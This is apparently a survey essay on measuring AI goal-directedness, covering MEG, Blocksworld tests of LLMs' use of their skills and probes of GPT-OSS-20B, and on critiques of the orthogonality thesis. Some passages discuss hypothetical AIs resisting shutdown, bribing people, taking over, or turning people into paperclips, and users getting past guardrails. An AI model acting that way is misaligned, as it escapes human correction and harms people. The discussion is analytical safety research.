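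Skill is harder to remove from the score. For an agent that follows the exponential formula in a single decision, MEG equals the divergence of its policy from the uniform default, which was already used to measure the arrow's length. With the second step, incompetent agents can score above zero, but they still score lower than competent ones.

MacDermott and colleagues tested an agent that had to cross a grid of 4 by 10 squares beside a cliff while a wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. The policies they tested mixed the best moves with random ones. MEG for the task's own reward was 2.4 when the agent moved at random 10 per cent of the time, 0.20 at 50 per cent and 0.008 at 90 per cent. An unskilled agent trying its best could have made the same moves, and so received the same scores, as a skilled agent that often didn't try.

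The score also depends on how hard the goal is. As with optimisation power, it is lower when more outcomes satisfy the goal. Suppose a mouse can move in four directions and cheese lies in only one of them. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If cheese lies to both the north and the east, the most random way of always getting some is to choose each of those directions half the time, so a mouse that never misses scores only ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If cheese lies in all four directions, the mouse scores 0.

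The cliff experiment gave similar results. For agents that played perfectly, widening the goal from one square to three reduced the score from 37.8 to 16.8, though it rose slightly to 18.9 with four. MacDermott and colleagues also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best fitted the agents' behaviour. The score for that function stayed between 32 and 36, because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than one that rewarded every goal square. Similarly, a mouse that always goes north when cheese lies to the north and east scores 0.69 for wanting cheese but 1.39 for wanting the cheese in the north.

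If an agent can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its MEG for the earlier outcome is at least as high as for the later one, provided that the observer uses the best-fitting utility function for each. A mouse that can get cheese only by reaching a certain corner therefore has at least as high an MEG for the corner as for the cheese. This helps an observer who has to judge the mouse before seeing the final result. But a high score for the corner doesn't show whether reaching it is a final goal or only an instrumental one.

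The observer must also decide which outcomes a goal can refer to. If it can refer to the agent's own moves, any agent with fixed habits gets the maximum score, since the goal of making those moves predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. But a mouse that wants warmth may score low because the observer didn't measure the temperature. MacDermott and colleagues treat MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness, whereas Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

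### Performance compared with measured skill

Tom Everitt, who also worked on MEG, later helped to develop a measure that divides by skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that success at a task probably reveals more about capability than about goal-directedness. They define a model's goal-directedness as how far it tends to apply the skills and resources it has to the goal that someone sets it, and calculate it as

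(actual performance − random performance) / (achievable performance − random performance).

Achievable performance is how well the model would do if it made full use of its skills. A score of 1 means it makes full use of them, and 0 means it performs at chance. A negative score means it does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the testers have underestimated its skills.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, whose heights are random numbers between 5 and 10 centimetres. Two blocks chosen at random give an average of 15 centimetres, and the two tallest give 17.5. If the model measures well enough to average 17 but its towers average 16.5, it has gained 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random choice, so it scores 0.75. A model that measures badly and could average only 16 scores 1 if its towers average 16.

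The agents that draw actions at random show how this differs from MEG. Each wants one of three actions and keeps the best one it draws.

| Agent | Draws it can afford | Draws it makes | Chance of the best action | MEG, in nats | Share of capability used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, full effort | 2 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Strong, partial effort | 6 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Strong, full effort | 6 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 1 |

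MEG is the same for the first two agents because they behave identically. The last column differs between them, but filling it in requires already knowing how many draws each agent can make.

### The block-building tests

Everitt and colleagues broke large tasks into small ones to find out what language models can do. They used four main tasks in Blocksworld, a simulated world of blocks.

- **Information Gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height. The model can measure each block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the height.
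- **Cognitive Effort:** given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible.
- **Plan and Execute:** do the same, but also build the towers move by move. Each move has a 20 per cent chance of turning into a random one, and there is a 20 per cent chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia interrupts the model.
- **Combined:** build the two towers without knowing the heights in advance.

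They then tested the skills separately. For Information Gathering, for example, they asked each model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors of this size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that looked tallest. The average tower height over 10,000 runs was the model's achievable performance.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model attempted every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Models that reason at length before answering often invented the environment's replies, so the main results exclude them.

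Most of the models failed to use their skills fully, even though five blocks can form two towers in only 15 ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Their scores on Information Gathering and the Combined task seemed slightly below 1, but the gap was too small to be sure. Models usually fell short by taking too few measurements. Every model measured a block fewer times when estimating its height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task.

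In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. One reading was 11.32 centimetres, although no block was taller than 10. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it didn't, and it built poor towers. For a block 8 centimetres tall, the typical error of a single reading is 0.8 centimetres, and averaging 16 readings would have reduced it to 0.2.

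Across all eight models, goal-directedness correlated only weakly with task performance. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes in Plan and Execute but scored very high for goal-directedness, because they built towers as well there as they did when building was the only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building in isolation but did no better than the others at the full task, so they scored lower for goal-directedness.

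The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues also asked them to build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed partway through, and recorded whether they started over. Apart from the Gemini models, those that scored higher on the main tasks were more likely to rebuild. This suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model, at least within Blocksworld.

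Encouragement had a modest effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash's towers in Information Gathering improved when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it" and got worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. The difference was largest with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its measured skills would allow.

### What a low score could mean

Models often do worse when a conversation gets long, which could have lowered their scores without any lack of effort. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they did the whole task by themselves, so length was not the main cause, though it may have been for Gemini 1.5 Flash on some tasks. The models might also have scored lower because they failed to see how the small skills fit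 together. This is unlikely, because the transcripts show that they nearly always had the right approach, although in three of the tasks they needed a reminder in the instructions that their first arrangement might not be the best.

The estimate of skill is less reliable because it comes from another task, where the model may not do its best either. Gemini 1.5 Flash, asked only for the height of one block, took readings of 8.90, 10.47 and 8.41 centimetres and gave their average, 9.26. The true height was 9.46. The model could have taken as many readings as it liked to get a more accurate average. If a model takes three readings in the small task and three in the large one, it scores 1 for measuring, however many it could have taken. The score therefore measures how much less effort a model makes in a large task than in a small one, and overstates the goal-directedness of a model that makes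 little effort in either.

The scores describe eight models from early 2025. Newer models have replaced all of them and may use their skills more or less fully. Others can repeat the tests because Everitt and colleagues published their code. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of settings before anyone treats goal-directedness as an established trait.

A defender of the two-part view can reply that further goals explain differences in effort. The gardener in the deckchair wants tomatoes, beans and rest. With a third axis for rest, the neighbours' arrows no longer coincide, and both gardeners may be doing all they can to get what they want. Everitt and colleagues grant that language models may be similar. Developers may have trained them to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 20 times. A model that takes one reading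 may be using all its skill to pursue both accuracy and brevity.

The results fit this explanation as well as they fit a lack of effort. A stable preference for brevity would also put the models in the same order on every task, and encouragement might work by making accuracy matter more. Even a general dislike of effort seems to be a goal, that of avoiding effort. The third part is still useful to a tester who has given a model a task and doesn't know its other goals, because the tester can work out how much of the model's skill goes into the task without finding out where the rest goes.

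### Looking inside a model

An agent can also fail because it is wrong about where things are. A driver with an outdated map may take a bad route while trying as hard as possible to arrive. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases inside GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model.

The model had to reach a goal square in a grid, choosing one move at a time. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from empty grids to mazes. Arghal and colleagues let the model see the whole grid because, in early tests with hidden squares, it kept walking towards known dead ends, and it was hard to tell whether it lacked ability or purpose. They compared the model's moves with the best moves, which they found with a standard search algorithm.

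On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves were among the best available, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest. The figure was 100 per cent for empty grids and 66.6 per cent for the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model's success therefore depended on how hard the route was and not on the direction of the goal.

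Objects that looked like goals did affect the model. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another grid, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent when there was no key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training data that keys lead to progress in games. If so, it made some of its mistakes because it was drawn towards something other than the goal, and anyone who simply counted good moves would mistake this for a lack of skill.

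Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that try to read information from the model's internal activity, to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. The better type of probe correctly identified what was in about 70 per cent of squares. It usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions, within two steps on average even on the largest grids, but was less reliable about walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on these reconstructed maps. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's mistaken moves on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one, ranging from 37.4 per cent in the most maze-like grids to 88.4 per cent in fairly open ones.

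Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the percentages probably overstate it. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring an agent closer to its goal, so a wrong map will make some mistakes look correct by chance. The researchers also trained the probes to recover the real grid, so an error in a reconstructed map may come from the probe rather than the model. Across all moves, the real grid explained the model's behaviour better than the reconstructed maps did (about 87 per cent against 82.5). The maps did better when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but any move is more likely to be right for at least one of ten positions than for a single position.

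They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal activity. The decoder got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned about the grid, and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. After the reasoning, it did worse on sequences this long, and the reconstructed maps also became less accurate. The model may shift from representing the whole grid to representing its next moves.

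A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Arghal and colleagues altered GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity as if the model or the goal had moved, and checked whether its choice of move changed. Altering a single layer at the places where the probes had read the maps had no effect. The choices changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or immediately before the answer. So GPT-OSS-20B contains a rough map and part of a plan, but it isn't yet clear that it uses the map the probes found to choose its moves.

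## The case that intelligence and goals cannot be cleanly separated

Measuring how much of its skill an agent applies to a goal makes sense only if the goal stays fixed while the skill varies. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that real agents' goals stay fixed in this way. Critics may think that certain combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or only that they are unlikely to arise or last. Or they may accept that every combination is possible but still find separating intelligence from goals a misleading way to describe a mind.

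People on both sides confuse claims about what is possible with claims about what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some people who worry about AI defend only the possibility of a hostile superintelligence, but then write as if intelligence and motives had almost no relationship. Their opponents can make the reverse mistake by showing that a combination of intelligence and goals is unlikely and concluding that it can't exist.

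### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but doesn't bring all agents to the same ones. She places this view, the obliqueness thesis, between two others. The strong orthogonality thesis is that an agent's values have basically nothing to do with its intelligence. The other, which she calls the diagonality thesis, is that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

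Her main argument uses two standards of ideal rationality. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every possibility and updates it by a fixed rule, Bayes' theorem, as evidence comes in. A VNM agent, named after von Neumann and Morgenstern, has preferences consistent enough for a utility function to represent them. For example, if it prefers tomatoes to beans and beans to peas, it also prefers tomatoes to peas.

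1. In a complex environment, meeting both standards takes more computation than any real agent has.
2. Agents with little intelligence therefore tend to have beliefs and values that are far from meeting them.
3. Inconsistent preferences are costly, so highly intelligent agents tend to get rid of them.
4. An agent's values therefore tend to change as it becomes more intelligent.

The first premise is easy to believe. A complete table of probabilities for 300 yes-or-no questions would have about 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The third premise rests on what economists call a money pump. Suppose a gardener prefers tomatoes to beans, beans to peas, and peas to tomatoes. Starting with peas, she will pay a penny to swap them for beans, another to swap the beans for tomatoes, and a third to swap the tomatoes for peas. She then has the peas she started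 with and is three pence poorer.

The same example shows why Taylor also rejects convergence. The gardener can escape the pump by reversing any one of her three preferences, and each reversal puts a different crop at the top. Consistency requires her to reverse one, but doesn't determine which. More generally, the two standards leave open the initial probability of anything that no evidence could test, as well as the utility function, so an agent that wanted only paperclips could satisfy both.

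A defender of the separation can reply that low intelligence only adds errors to a consistent goal. In the theory of bounded choice, an agent with β = 0 ignores its utility function U and picks at random. Its choices between three pairs of crops will form a cycle a quarter of the time, and raising β will remove the cycle without changing U. But this can't explain a gardener who makes the same three cyclic choices every day, because no single ranking makes all three more likely than not. She never had a consistent goal that could stay fixed as she learned. The exponential formula assumes that every agent, however limited, has a complete utility function, which is what Taylor disputes.

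Taylor's other model is logical induction, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities are prices in a betting market where a growing number of programs trade and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements are undecidable, meaning the axioms neither prove nor refute them. Their probabilities can end up at almost any value, but they still shift over time to fit the probabilities of other statements. If a designer wrote an agent's utilities as undecidable statements, the agent would revise them as it thought, and two such agents could still reach very different utilities.

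A designer could avoid this by storing the utilities separately, as the chess program stores its scores. Taylor answers that simple designs of this sort tend to break down with enough computing power. A system that searches through huge numbers of programs may find one that has its own aims and then takes over. Taylor allows that someone may find a division that prevents this, but expects it to look very different from the obvious one.

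The strong thesis that Taylor attacks comes from Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, which supports it with a story. An alien offers people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make, and they would have no special difficulty working out how to make many. Taylor accepts this but points out that the people want the wealth, and make paperclips only because of what they believe about the alien. As they became more intelligent, they would revise their beliefs about what the alien rewards. So the story shows that ordinary intelligence can serve a strange goal, but not that the goal would stay the same as intelligence grew.

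Taylor's thesis is mainly about tendencies and whether the division is useful. She thinks the Bayes/VNM argument also casts doubt on Bostrom's weaker thesis, since very inconsistent values would limit an agent's intelligence, but this argument applies only to inconsistent values. She roughly guesses that values lie about 3 degrees from the diagonal, which is close to full convergence. She admits it's unclear what this number means, and nobody has defined the axes well enough to measure the angle.

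### Whether learning changes what a goal means

*A semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis* claims that any knowledge an agent can use in its plans changes its final goal. It borrows from semiotics, the study of signs, the idea that a sign gets its meaning from its relations to other signs. An agent that plans has to represent its goal with a sign. Learning adds new signs and connects them to the old ones, which changes what the sign for the goal means.

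The critique's example is an AI that has learned to find yellow cheese in a video-game maze. A simple version represents its goal as a colour and shape in the maze. A superintelligent version represents the maze as part of a game and the cheese as a digital object that a programmer can create, so if the cheese turns white, it may plan to have somebody build a new maze with yellow cheese in it.

One reader replied that understanding a goal more richly doesn't necessarily make it a different goal. A child and a chemist who both want a glass of water know very different things about water, but the same drink satisfies both. If every useful belief produced a new goal, a runner who learned that stretching prevents injuries would have changed her goal as surely as one who gave up running. The critique therefore makes the distinction between goals and knowledge useless by definition, and we would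 need another word for what the runner still wants.

But the cheese example reveals a gap. An AI that has seen only yellow cheese may have no settled preference between white cheese and a yellow ball. Once it learns that colour and shape can vary independently, it has to choose between them, and its old goal doesn't determine which.

### Intelligence that evolved to serve survival

Heylighen argues that in living things, values and knowledge developed together. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself from food and energy, and natural selection eliminates those that do it badly. Organisms have therefore evolved mechanisms that reject a harmful action before it kills them. Heylighen, following the theorist Donald Campbell, calls these mechanisms vicarious selectors. For example, a bitter taste can make an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison kills it.

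A berry's bitter taste is both a value and a prediction, because it makes an animal reject the berry and indicates that eating it may cause illness. Vision also picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores a neutral background, so an animal never has a value-free picture of the world to which it later adds preferences.

Heylighen thinks any intelligence in the real world needs values to tell it what to ignore. A game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways. A player who tried to consider them all before deciding which mattered would never move. This is an example of the frame problem, AI researchers' name for the general difficulty of working out what is relevant.

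This is a good argument that a mind needs some values, but it doesn't favour any particular ones. A chess program handles all those sequences by using its scores to abandon bad lines early, and the copy that plays to lose can use the reversed scores the same way. The origin of an ability also doesn't limit its use. Fishing crews use sonar to find cod, although bats evolved echolocation to find insects and avoid obstacles. The evolutionary argument does give a reason to expect that an agent will lose skill if its goal changes, since it has learned to notice only what mattered for the old goal.

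Heylighen doesn't extend the argument directly to machines. An AI system doesn't have to feed or repair itself, and developers select it for its usefulness to people, so in his view it has no drive to survive or dominate. It has "acquired preferences" instead of inherent values. But a large language model picks up values from human writing. He therefore says that if a user asked one to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it would never suggest people as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes this a plausible next step.

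Some of Heylighen's own remarks count against this. He writes that developers have to add guardrails because users ask for bomb-making instructions and blackmail notes, and that there is no guarantee users won't get round them. A model that writes a good blackmail note once its guardrails fail has kept the knowledge without the restraint, so knowledge and values can be separated later even if the model learned them together from the training text.

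Systems that learn mainly from reward fit the evolutionary argument even less well. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, observes that developers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward, provided the reward comes often enough. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles endlessly because doing so collects points. Dung leaves open whether just any reward could teach a system to handle a wide range of real-world tasks. If only some rewards can produce such broad ability, then capability would restrict goals, but because of how systems are trained rather than what helps them survive.

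Heylighen has a strong case that the division between intelligence and goals is artificial for animals, but for language models he has shown at most a tendency, which developers and users can weaken.

### What competition favours

Even if every combination of intelligence and goal is possible, some may not last. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but eventually a puff of wind knocks it over, and it won't stand up again by itself. In the same way, an AI that doesn't waste resources on paperclips will get better at surviving than those that do, and will eventually displace them.

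How much this matters depends on how long the competition lasts. Suppose two AIs double their resources every year, but one of them uses 1 per cent of its resources to make paperclips before each doubling. After ten years it still has about 90 per cent as much as its rival, but after 690 years it has only about a thousandth as much.

The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, also predicts that the most successful agents will end up wanting greater intelligence above all. It argues that selection tends to turn useful means into ends that agents value for their own sake, and that intelligence is useful in every niche, unlike a claw, which helps an animal in only one. It also argues that goals broaden as minds improve. For example, the primate urge to explore the next valley became, in humans, a project to map the cosmic microwave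 background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

A patient paperclip maximiser could avoid the yearly loss by making no paperclips until it had beaten its rivals. According to the essay, such an agent could do science and gather resources in the meantime, but it would probably lose its goal once it saw that the goal was an accident of its training. It's not clear why this discovery should change the goal, since parents who learn that evolution made them love their children don't usually love them any less.

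Competition doesn't always favour the most intelligent. One commenter on the essay gave the example of ants, which are enormously successful without being very clever. Simple agents that copied themselves quickly and with few resources might overwhelm more intelligent ones. Thinking takes energy, so selection favours more of it only when the benefit outweighs the energy used.

According to the essay, the main question is whether a single AI might win early and prevent all further competition. In the example above, ten years of competition would hardly disadvantage the AI that makes paperclips. The essay answers that the winner would still have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants, all of which are hard. But this only gives the winner a reason to stay intelligent, not to value intelligence for its own sake.

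People are ambiguous evidence. They build particle accelerators, which suggests that their goals have grown with their intelligence, but they also use birth control, which suggests that intelligent agents can pursue their own aims against selection pressure for at least a while. The essay's dispute with orthogonality is entirely about tendencies. It usefully lists evidence that would count against its view, including AI systems that keep their literal training targets through large changes in their concepts, and agents with narrow goals that regularly beat agents that seek intelligence.

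### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, conclude that the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity is invalid. They reconstruct it with two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true by itself, but that the two use "intelligence" in different senses. The first is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence only greater, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end.

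They argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because a machine that surpasses people should be able to rethink its goals, as people do. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful, because programs already play Go far better than any human but have no information about anything beyond the board and pose no threat.

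A Go program would have to consider more than the game itself to become dangerous. It might realise that it can't win if somebody switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system capable of these thoughts couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They write that the line between the two kinds of thought "seems to be arbitrary."

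Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it's true. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. An agent that wants only to win might use "better" to mean "leads to more wins", and in that sense keeping a promise isn't better if it doesn't change the number of wins. The line is therefore less arbitrary than it looks, because being switched off affects how many games the program wins, while the question of whether winning is worthwhile does not.

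But people do revise their goals, and this still needs explaining. Dung suggests that humans' final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is hard to reconcile with hunger strikers, some of whom starve to death for a cause. They presumably still feel hungry, so the drive remains, but something they adopted through reflection overrides it. Häggström instead argues that people are confused about what they ultimately want, if they have final goals at all.

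The human mind is the best example of general intelligence we have. If it does not consist of a fixed ranking of goals and a planner that serves it, Müller and Cannon are right that separating intelligence from goals describes people badly. Their criticism of the argument about AI would still fail, because both premises of that argument can use instrumental intelligence, as long as it applies to the wider world and not only to a board game. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, so they mostly object to applying it to minds like ours.

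### Moral truth and motivation

Häggström's reply assumes that "better" means nothing apart from the agent's own goal. Moral realists disagree, because they hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) argues that a machine able to take over the world would surely know calculus, even though mathematical truths aren't physical objects it could observe. If it could work out such truths, it should also be able to work out moral ones, such as that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. Being fully rational, it would then stop making paperclips.

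Häggström concedes that this would defeat most of his case, including his answer to Lindenfors about the AI that gives up paperclips, which he admits was slightly circular. But he points out that the realist needs three claims to be true together:

- moral truths exist;
- any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them;
- any such agent that discovers them will act on them.

Without the third, a Go program could learn that its plan violates the true morality and carry on, because it cares only about Go.

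Philosophers disagree about the first and third claims. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent towards moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. The realist's argument therefore seems to rest on a minority position, though a survey can't settle whether that position is correct.

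Dung also argues that internalism wouldn't help even if it were true. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice but never feel any inclination to follow it. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say that the professor's statements aren't genuine moral judgements because the motivation is missing. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Internalism is a theory about which statements count as moral judgements, so it doesn't predict what the superintelligence will do.

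A realist could answer that a mind incapable of genuine moral judgement lacks something that people have, and so doesn't surpass them in every domain. That may be true, but as Bostrom pointed out, a mind could lack moral judgement and still be superb at engineering and persuasion. The realist would then be right not to call it a "superintelligence", but it could still use those abilities to make paperclips.

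The philosopher Alan Gewirth, whose work Armstrong mentions, tried to derive morality from consistency alone. Roughly, he argued that every agent needs freedom and well-being in order to act, so it must claim a right to them. Since it bases this claim only on being an agent, it must grant the same right to every other agent. If this works, no consistent agent could want to turn people into paperclips, which is a much stronger conclusion than Taylor's or Heylighen's. The argument is weakest where it moves from needing something to claiming a right to it. A paperclip maximiser can recognise that it needs electricity, and defend its power station, without believing that anyone has a duty not to interfere.

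Bentham's Bulldog claims much less than Gewirth and gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance of being true. But a realist who accepts all three of Häggström's claims rules out the possibility that a sufficiently intelligent agent could keep an immoral goal.

History offers a little evidence about whether intelligence improves motives. Armstrong notes that great scientists have included the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton, and Teichmüller, whom he lists among those who did evil things. These examples show that exceptional intelligence, at least within the human range, doesn't guarantee good character. But a handful of famous names isn't a fair sample, so it can't show that intelligence and character are unrelated.

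## Whether behaviour can reveal goal and capability separately

Even if an agent's goal and capability are separate, an observer sees only the behaviour they produce together. Many different combinations of goal and capability can produce the same behaviour, so the observer might be unable to tell the two apart.

### Scale and sign

Suppose two gardeners choose each morning between watering the tomatoes, which need it, and the beans, which don't. One is an expert who gains 1 unit of utility U from the right choice and has an inverse temperature β of 2. The other is a novice who cares twice as much, so gains 2 units, but has a β of 1. The exponential policy depends only on the product of β and U, so both water the tomatoes e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 88 per cent of the time.

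Economists face the same problem with the logit model, an exponential formula for predicting choices. Bierlaire, in *Choice with multiple alternatives*, explains that data on choices determine only the product of the scale and the weights people give to features such as price. Economists therefore usually set the scale to 1. Bierlaire warns that a parameter may exist even if the data can't identify it. If a course raised each gardener's β by 1, the expert would choose correctly 95 per cent of the time and the novice 98 per cent, but no one could have predicted the difference from their earlier behaviour.

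Fixing the utility scale from 0 to 1 gives both gardeners a β of 2, but only by counting the novice's keenness as skill.

A perfect agent, one with infinite β, reveals even less about how strong its preferences are. A perfect gardener who slightly prefers healthy tomatoes waters them every day, and so does one who is desperate for them. An observer can estimate the strength of a preference only from an agent that sometimes makes mistakes.

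The sign of a goal is ambiguous too. A chess program that always picks the move with the highest score plays exactly like one that stores every score with the opposite sign and always picks the lowest. If the first program's score is U, the second could be described as having the goal −U and being as bad as possible at achieving it. Getting the sign wrong matters more than getting the scale wrong, because a helper who doubles every value in the gardener's goal will still water the tomatoes, while one who reverses every sign will pull them up.

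### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that these ambiguities are special cases of a much larger one. They study inverse reinforcement learning, where the aim is to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner p, which includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes, is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

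The theorem has two parts:

1. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
2. For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

The first part is true because a planner could output π whatever reward function it receives. The second part follows from what it means for a planner to be able to produce a policy. A grandmaster's games are therefore compatible with wanting to win, wanting to lose, or having no goal at all (a reward of zero everywhere). Watching more games can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

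The proof depends on counting any rule as a planner, even one that ignores its input. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to escape this result, though it is enough for many similar theorems. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and describe three pairs that can be built from π with very little extra code.

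| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Always outputs π | 0 for everything | The person has no goal |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | The person wants to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | The person always does what they least want |

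No compatible pair can be much simpler than the three in the table. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function produces π, so adding a few lines to a program for the pair gives a program for π. Suppose the shortest program for π is 1,000,000 bits long and the extra lines never take more than 200 bits. Every compatible pair then needs at least 999,800 bits, and the three in the table need at most 1,000,200.

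The pair people would consider correct also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. If these details took another 50,000 bits, and each extra bit halved a pair's probability, the correct pair would be extremely improbable.

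Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, and it is less convincing for machines than for people. The shortest description of a chess program's play may well be the program itself, including its search and its scores. The correct pair would then be about as simple as the three in the table, but simplicity still wouldn't distinguish it from them.

The problem of the sign doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged and takes only a few more bits to describe, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

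All these comparisons assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign have short programs. Somebody could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single character, but only if they already knew which pair was correct. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help either, because a planner that always outputs π takes about as long to run as π itself.

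This matters to anyone who wants to help a person whose goal they don't know. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues about how far a policy falls short of the best possible outcome. If the largest possible shortfall is 100, every policy the helper could choose falls short by at least 50 for some reward function, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule that function out.

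### Dennett's intentional stance

People judge each other's aims all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) suggests what these might be. To take what Dennett calls the intentional stance towards something, an observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and "revises downward as circumstances dictate". Dennett lists survival, food and comfort among the basic desires, and says that attributing a bizarre or harmful desire requires a special explanation. An observer who starts this way won't seriously consider that a grandmaster is a hopeless player who wants to lose.

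Dennett holds that anything this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988). His example in *Real Patterns* is a chess computer that could be built in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. The computer would take up roughly 10¹³ cells. An observer who treats it as a chess player can predict its next move by thinking of a good one, whereas predicting the move from the rule would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

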